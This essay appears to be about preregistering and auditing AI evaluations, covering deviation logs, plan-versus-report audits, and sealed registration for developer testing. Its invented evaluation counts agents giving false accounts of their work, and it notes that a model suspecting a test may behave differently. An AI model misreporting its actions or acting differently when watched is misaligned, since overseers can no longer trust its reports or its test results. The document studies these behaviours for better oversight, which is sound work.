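In the protocol of Thomas and colleagues, researchers register a procedure now and run it on the first eligible model to appear, which is possible because new models are released steadily. The registration must list eligible models precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Researchers can name families of models and add conditions such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score.

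Besides the food diaries, Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They asked models which reviews AI had written, and the right answer was none. They tried 20 models from four companies with 11 configurations, which varied the wording, the examples, the sampling settings and whether the model judged one or ten items at a time.

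| Task | Correct result | Counted as "hacked" | Hacked cases | Did not recur on the next model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reviews written by AI | 0% | 3% or more | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Second day lower in calories | 50% | 53% or more | 44 | 32 (73%) |

The two percentages are similar but mean different things. On the diary task, most of the hacked configurations had probably crossed the threshold by chance. On the review task, some of the bias carried over to the next model, where hacked configurations crossed the threshold again 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all usable combinations of model and configuration. In four of the six cases that recurred, the prompt asked for ten reviews at once, which evidently led several models in a row to make the same mistake.

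A researcher who wanted a false result could try to pick a configuration likely to keep producing it after the model changes. Thomas and colleagues simulated two such strategies, choosing either the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of attempts still failed. When they used only a single company's models, at least half failed, but those figures come from few cases.

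They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Seven cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and its 95% interval runs from about 49% to 97%.

All seven cases in this part of the study come from GPT-5.4, which is a deviation because the model was not on the registered list of pilot models. OpenAI had released it only shortly before. A footnote discloses this, and readers can use the published results to check whether it mattered. GPT-5.3 Chat, the previous model, had five hacked configurations, and none of them worked on Grok 4.20, so adding GPT-5.4 made the protocol look slightly worse.

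The researchers used the diary task to check whether the safeguard also suppressed real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. The next model detected the effect again about as often as the original model did in a repeat measurement. This is reassuring, but the check used the same lenient threshold of 53%. With 100 pairs, statistical significance would require 59%, and only 2 of the 44 hacked diary results reached that.

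A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model from any of the four companies. The wait would have been longer for a study limited to one company.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two tasks, each with two possible answers and 100 items. They also consider the objection that a researcher could simply use a newer model without registering anything. They reply that the researcher could search for a configuration that hacks the newer model, and that four of the six models released after their registration had at least one such configuration.

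In safety research, the protocol suits claims about models in general. Suppose a team finds that current agents give more false accounts when their instructions mention a tool they don't have. The team could register that comparison for the next eligible model. If the effect appears again, it probably didn't come from prompts tuned to the older models.

A result that does not reappear on the next model is harder to interpret. If the study used a model to count the calories in a diary, the correct count is the same whichever model reads it, so a result that vanishes was probably false. But how often an agent misleads its users is a property of the agent, so it can change between versions. The large fall in Gemini's attempts at harmful persuasion does not suggest that the earlier measurements were wrong, since the newer version may behave better.

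The protocol can't replace an evaluation of one named snapshot before release. The next eligible model may even come from a different company. Outside evaluators can still borrow the main idea by registering their final prompts and scenarios before the developer gives them access, so they can't tune the test to the model whose release depends on it.

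## Reporting deviations and checking a finished evaluation against its plan

Evaluators who correct a prompt, repeat a run or restart on a new version of the model should tell readers what they did. They can do this in a deviation log, a dated list of every departure from the plan with its reason, timing and effect on the result. A reader who has the log, the registration and the run records can check the evaluation against its plan.

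### What to put in a deviation log

The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* describes a table that the psychologists Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton designed for reporting deviations. For each deviation, researchers enter its type, reason and timing, the original plan, what they did instead, and how the change affects the interpretation of the results. They separately list unregistered steps, which are decisions the plan left open, such as which date to put in a prompt. The journal *Psychological Science* now requires authors to state which parts of a study they preregistered and whether they deviated, and strongly encourages them to fill in this table.

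The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* offers a deviation template as a web app. Researchers export the finished log as a PDF, submit it to an archive and link it to the preregistration, so readers of the plan can also find the changes.

An AI evaluation needs more detail about timing than "during data collection", which could mean before anyone had graded a transcript or after the team had seen 120 scores. The difference can determine whether the result is confirmatory, so the log should record what the people who made the decision to deviate had seen by then. The appendix of *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* records this for every exception, along with the date, the reason and the rule that applied.

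People sometimes notice a deviation long after it happened, so each entry may need both dates. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a series of mostly preregistered studies that an AI research agent ran under a human author's direction. Some safeguards, such as a limit on spending, turned out to be narrower than the plan had specified. The paper discloses these faults but doesn't call them amendments, which is right because nobody had recorded them in advance.

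The log should also include choices between two readings of the plan. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* describes one such choice. While auditing their own paper, the researchers found that the two cases listed under one of their rules did not cover every possible result. One claim failed under the general rule but was inconclusive under a narrower reading. Because they had already seen the outputs, they followed the general rule and reported the totals for both readings.

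### Three entries for the invented evaluation

In this version of the invented evaluation, three things go wrong in the same month. The evaluators grade all the transcripts on 20 May and find 10 false accounts in 400 scenarios.

| Field | Prompt fix | Rerun | Version change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered text | "You can search the archive of old records" | "Count a run with no final message as invalid. Do not rerun it" | "Use one snapshot for all 400 runs" |
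| What happened | The evaluators deleted the sentence and ran all 400 scenarios | An engineer repeated two runs that had reached the step limit | The last 40 runs used a newer version |
| Reason | The team had removed the search tool | The engineer mistook the step limit for an outage | The provider redirected the identifier |
| Date of change | 5 May | 14 May | 15 May |
| Date noticed | 5 May | 22 May | 21 May |
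| Seen when deciding what to do | An error log without the agent's messages | Two unfinished transcripts, no scores | All the scores |
| Runs affected | 120 set aside, 400 new | 2 | 40 |
| Result with the change | 10 of 400, a pass | 10 of 400, a pass | 10 of 400, a pass |
| Result without it | 9 of 120 under the old prompt | 10 false accounts and 2 invalid runs, still a pass | 8 of 360 and 2 invalid runs, no verdict |

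The prompt fix is the archive amendment from the earlier example. The log should include the hash of each prompt version so a reader can match each run to the text it used.

The rerun broke a rule, but the evaluators kept the two original transcripts, so they can restore the registered result. Ten false accounts and two invalid runs add up to 12, which is just within the limit for passing. If the engineer had repeated a third run of this kind, the evaluators could not have reached a verdict under the registered rule.

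The version change is the most serious of the three, because the plan specified a verdict on one snapshot after 400 runs. The registered version gave 8 false accounts in 360 runs, with an upper bound of about 4.0%, or 4.7% if both invalid runs count as false accounts. This is encouraging, but the evaluators decided to rely on those 360 runs after seeing the scores, so the result is exploratory.

### Where to report each deviation

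A deviation belongs in the abstract if it changes the verdict, the model or the question that the evaluation answers, because many people read only the abstract and a release decision may depend on it. The version change therefore goes there. The prompt fix goes in the main text, along with the 9 false accounts in 120 runs under the old wording. The rerun can go in an appendix, since restoring the two original runs doesn't change the verdict.

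Evaluators should relabel a result as exploratory if anyone who chose a change to the plan had seen relevant scores, if the result includes pilot data, or if the change altered the estimand. Results that the deviation could not have affected can stay confirmatory.

A footnote may be enough to report a small change if it states how the change affected the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly assigned 246 programming tasks to be done with or without AI tools. They disclose in a footnote that they had randomised 25 early tasks differently. They kept these tasks for statistical power and report that leaving them out does not change the results.

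*Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, reports its main deviations in the paper, including a change of model. Smaller ones are in a timestamped register that readers can request. Listing them in an appendix would be better, because readers should be able to judge which deviations are small. One published entry, a good model of brevity, records that the plan included a method for filling in missing capability scores, that the researchers never used it, and that they checked it would not have filled in any.

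The Association for Psychological Science reports a survey of 34 psychology journal editors, who said that disclosed deviations would not significantly change their view of a manuscript. They said they would react negatively to undisclosed deviations that came to light during review. The survey is small and covers only what editors say they would do, but it does not support the worry that a long deviation log will make an evaluator's work look careless.

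### An audit in six steps

A reader can check a finished evaluation as follows.

1. Find the earliest registration and every later version. Compare the dates with the first entry in the run log.
2. List what the plan fixes: each outcome and its rank, the model identifier, the prompts, the grader, the rules for invalid outputs, the number of runs and the decision rule.
3. Match each item to the report. Mark it as reported as planned, changed and declared, changed without declaration, demoted, missing, or too vague to check.
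4. Look for outcomes in the report that the plan does not contain, and note whether the evaluators declared them as new.
5. Compare the hash of every registered prompt with the hashes in the run log. Compare the number of runs started with the number reported.
6. Apply the registered decision rule to the raw scores.

The treatment of outcomes follows COMPare, the audit of medical trials, which counted a declared change as correct reporting. Goldacre and colleagues put their protocol and a blank assessment sheet online for other teams to use. They at first mistakenly recorded one outcome as missing because the trial report described it in very different words from the plan. A keyword search is therefore not enough to establish that an outcome is missing.

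Authors can do much of the matching between plan and manuscript themselves. In Cambridge University Press' *Pre-Registration Reporting Table*, they list each part of the plan, the page where the manuscript reports it, and any deviation. They may not delete a row just because they failed to register that item, so gaps in the plan stay visible.

Software can help too. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a model from a different company reviewed each report, with access to the raw records and instructions to rerun the analysis, recalculate the intervals and check every sentence. The paper warns that the remaining defects are those that look right to a language model. People should therefore check a sample of the matches, especially where the plan and the report use different words for what may be the same outcome.

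### A worked audit

Suppose the invented evaluation registered one primary and four secondary outcomes. Half of its 400 scenarios are short tasks and half are long. The published report gives six outcomes, none labeled as new.

| Outcome | In the plan | In the report | Auditor's mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False accounts in all scenarios | Primary | Primary: 12 of 400 | As planned |
| Tools used without permission | Secondary | Secondary | As planned |
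| Invalid outputs | Secondary | Secondary | As planned |
| False accounts in long tasks | Secondary | Absent | Missing |
| Transcripts that mention a test | Secondary | Absent | Missing |
| False accounts in short tasks | Absent | 2 of 200 | Undeclared new |
| Tasks completed | Absent | Present | Undeclared new |
| Average helpfulness score | Absent | Present | Undeclared new |

The evaluators correctly reported the primary outcome and two of the four secondary outcomes. They left out the other two and added three new ones, so half of the outcomes in the report were not in the plan.

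The auditor can recover one missing result by subtraction. If there were 12 false accounts in total and 2 in short tasks, there were 10 in the 200 long tasks, a rate of 5% with an upper bound of about 8.3%. The report gives only the 1% rate for short tasks. Nobody can reconstruct how many transcripts mentioned being tested, and that omission may matter more, because a model that often suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

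The model still passes, since the primary outcome is within the limit. But suppose the run log contains 428 finished runs. The evaluators ran 28 scenarios twice, first with the registered prompt and then with a prompt that had a different hash, and counted only the second run of each. If the first runs contained three false accounts and the second runs none, the count under the registered prompt is 15 and the model fails.

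The auditor needs the text of both prompts to judge how much the wording changed. The evaluators may have had a good reason for the edit, but without a log entry the auditor can't tell what they had seen when they made it.

### The trial of AI help for laboratory novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for eight weeks. The primary outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of 77 people with AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of 76 without (6.6%).

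The researchers registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the trial started but before unblinding, when they learned who had been in which group. The paper reports the plan's primary outcome as primary and all four secondary outcomes as secondary, which is a perfect score by COMPare's method. The paper also describes several changes.

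| Original arrangement | Change | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 5% error in measuring liquids before moving on | At most 10%, or ten days of trying | Day 2 |
| At least 5 micrograms of DNA for the cloning milestone | At least 1 microgram | Before the first sample |
| At least 100 billion virus genome copies per millilitre | At least 20 billion | After the study, before unblinding |
| A two-proportion z-test | Fisher's exact test | Before unblinding |
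| The AI models available in June 2025 | GPT-5 added on 7 August, Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August | During the study |

The researchers lowered the virus threshold, which is part of the primary outcome, after the last participant had finished. They explain that they had supplied too little DNA for the original target to be realistic. They didn't yet know which group each participant was in, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour one group.

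The methods section doesn't give the completion rates under the old threshold, but that threshold was stricter, so applying it could only have removed successes. In the most lopsided case, all four successes with AI would still count and none of the five without AI would. Fisher's exact test would then give a p-value of about 0.06, so the primary result would still not have been significant.

The change of test mattered more for a secondary outcome. Hong and colleagues chose Fisher's test because the z-test is unreliable when successes are rare, as they were for the primary outcome. In the cell-growing task, however, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. Fisher's test gives p = 0.059 for this difference, while a plain z-test gives p = 0.042, which is below the customary 0.05. A z-test with a standard correction for small samples also gives 0.059. The timing of the change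 rules out an attempt to hide an effect. But because the study measures danger, readers should know that the choice of test determines whether one of the warning signs counts as significant.

Participants could use two new AI models, GPT-5 in the last 12 of 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 in the last five. Whether adding them was a deviation depends on the estimand. It was a deviation if the trial was meant to measure access to the models of June 2025, but not if it was meant to measure access to whatever was newest. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), counts four launches of leading models during the trial and concludes that rigorous trials don't fit companies' release schedules.

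An audit should also cover the wording of conclusions. The abstract correctly labels a pooled analysis as post hoc, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It doesn't give that label to a second analysis, of how far people progressed through each task, although the discussion treats that analysis as exploratory. The discussion also states that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance". The main comparison was not significant, so the support for this statement comes from people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025) and from faster completion.

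Finally, the auditor should compare the plan's assumptions with the results. The researchers chose their sample size expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Success was so rare that, by their calculation, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The primary result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

### A safety benchmark with a perfect list of outcomes

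*IatroBench*, the preregistered test of harmful omissions in medical answers, also reports its outcomes well. Its summary table lists all eight registered hypotheses, including those the data did not support. However, its settings and data need more attention from an auditor.

The registration specified no system prompt, but David Gringras, who ran the study, used "You are a helpful AI assistant." This may have had little effect, but confirming that would require runs without the prompt. In a larger deviation, 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results (69%) came from a pilot, although the plan excluded pilot data from the main analysis. The abstract gives both numbers but doesn't mention this exclusion. Gringras discloses it in the body of the paper but still lists the two main hypotheses as supported. Those results should be labeled exploratory because most of the scores come from the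 pilot.

The paper reports its handling of empty outputs better, because it gives results with and without the change. One measure compares how much models leave out when a patient asks and when a doctor asks. The registered rule excludes empty outputs, and under it GPT-5.2 withheld more from patients, with a gap of 0.41 points. Counting empty outputs as severe omissions reversed the gap to −0.52, because nearly all the empty outputs were replies to doctors.

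An auditor could not fully check the figures on harmful statements because Gringras had not kept the detailed records for the other 245 scores. The released score file also contained replacements for five pilot records, while the paper's analysis used the originals, so anyone recalculating the results from that file would need to know about the difference. Evaluators should therefore store the original transcripts and verdicts in a form that later edits can't overwrite.

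### A study without a registered plan to check

METR (2026) reported problems in its second study of how AI affects programmers' productivity, which began in August 2025. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably worsened the selection bias. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data very weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

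The account covers most of what a deviation log should contain, including the likely direction of the bias. But it doesn't mention a registered plan, so readers can't tell what would have led METR to call the data unreliable if the results had come out differently. A registered threshold, such as a maximum share of developers who hold back tasks, would have made that clear. METR did publish the estimates and the data, so readers can reach a different judgement.

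It would be unfair to examine the biology trial more closely than unregistered studies just because it has a plan to check it against. Simine Vazire, the editor of *Psychological Science*, told the Association for Psychological Science that if only preregistered studies face this scrutiny, researchers will have an incentive not to preregister. Readers can ask evaluators who had no plan how many prompts they tried, which runs they discarded and when they chose the outcome measure.

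### Vague plans and private registrations

If a plan specifies only "a standard office prompt", an auditor can't tell whether the prompt used deviated from it. The auditor can still count the items that are too vague to check and report that number beside the deviations. *Evaluation Cards* gives a useful minimum for what the plan should state: its scope, the claims it is meant to support, the types of task, the rules for selecting tasks and the kind of access to the model.

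When registrations are private, an audit can miss selective reporting even if every plan is exact. Suppose a team files five private plans for the invented evaluation, each with a different system prompt, and publishes only the one that led to a pass. Five attempts could raise a bad model's chance of passing to about 17%, yet the published report would match its registration.

The Cambridge University Press form includes a question about studies that authors registered but did not report. That helps when one registration covers several studies, but evaluators should also list every registration they have filed for the same model, including private ones. This list would add to the pilot history that Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose. A registry could also publish the number of plans each team has filed for a model snapshot while keeping the contents private. This count would be only a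 partial safeguard, because a dishonest team could file plans under several accounts.

### Confidential prompts

Some prompts, such as those about weapons, could be dangerous to publish. Evaluators can publish hashes instead, but outsiders can't judge from a hash whether a prompt was fair. If the prompt is short, someone might also guess it by hashing likely versions until one matches. Evaluators can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it and sharing the string only with the auditor.

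Publishing a separate hash for each of the 400 scenarios lets an auditor who has agreed to keep the scenarios secret check the text of a random sample of 40 against the hashes and the run log. If the evaluators changed 28 prompts without reporting it, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If they changed only four, the chance is about a third, so the auditor could easily miss a small number of targeted edits.

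Nobody should be able to redraw the sample until it looks clean. Hong and colleagues solved a similar problem when they assigned people to groups. They used random numbers that a US government agency publishes at fixed times, and they registered in advance which times they would use. An auditor could choose the 40 scenarios in the same way.

### Developers who report on their own models

A developer that tests its own model controls the prompts, the logs and the decision to publish. It can still preregister publicly, as OpenAI's researchers did with their forecasts of misbehaviour. But when the prompts are secret and the model is unreleased, outsiders may have nothing to check the report against.

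Sealed registration is one partial remedy. Before testing, the developer deposits the full plan, prompts and code with an independent organisation, which publishes only the date, the hashes and the name of the snapshot. After the test, the organisation compares the plan with the report and the run logs. It then publishes how many outcomes were missing, demoted or new, a list of deviations with sensitive details removed, and whether the verdict follows from the registered rule.

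The arrangement needs a deadline, because readers will see only the passes if the developer can keep failed evaluations sealed indefinitely. The organisation should therefore announce every deposit when it arrives and, after an agreed period, publish either the result or the fact that the developer has not supplied one.

The organisation's contract should also let it publish its findings, including unfavourable ones, without the developer's approval, except for narrow deletions for security. Readers should know who funds the organisation. The biology trial is a useful example of disclosure. Its paper states that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board that assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. It also states that the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

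A developer could run the same test privately and deposit the sealed plan only after a pass, and the plan wouldn't show this. The logs a developer supplies may also leave out runs. The organisation can reduce both risks by writing the scenarios itself, withholding them until the developer has deposited everything else, and running the model through an account whose records the organisation controls.
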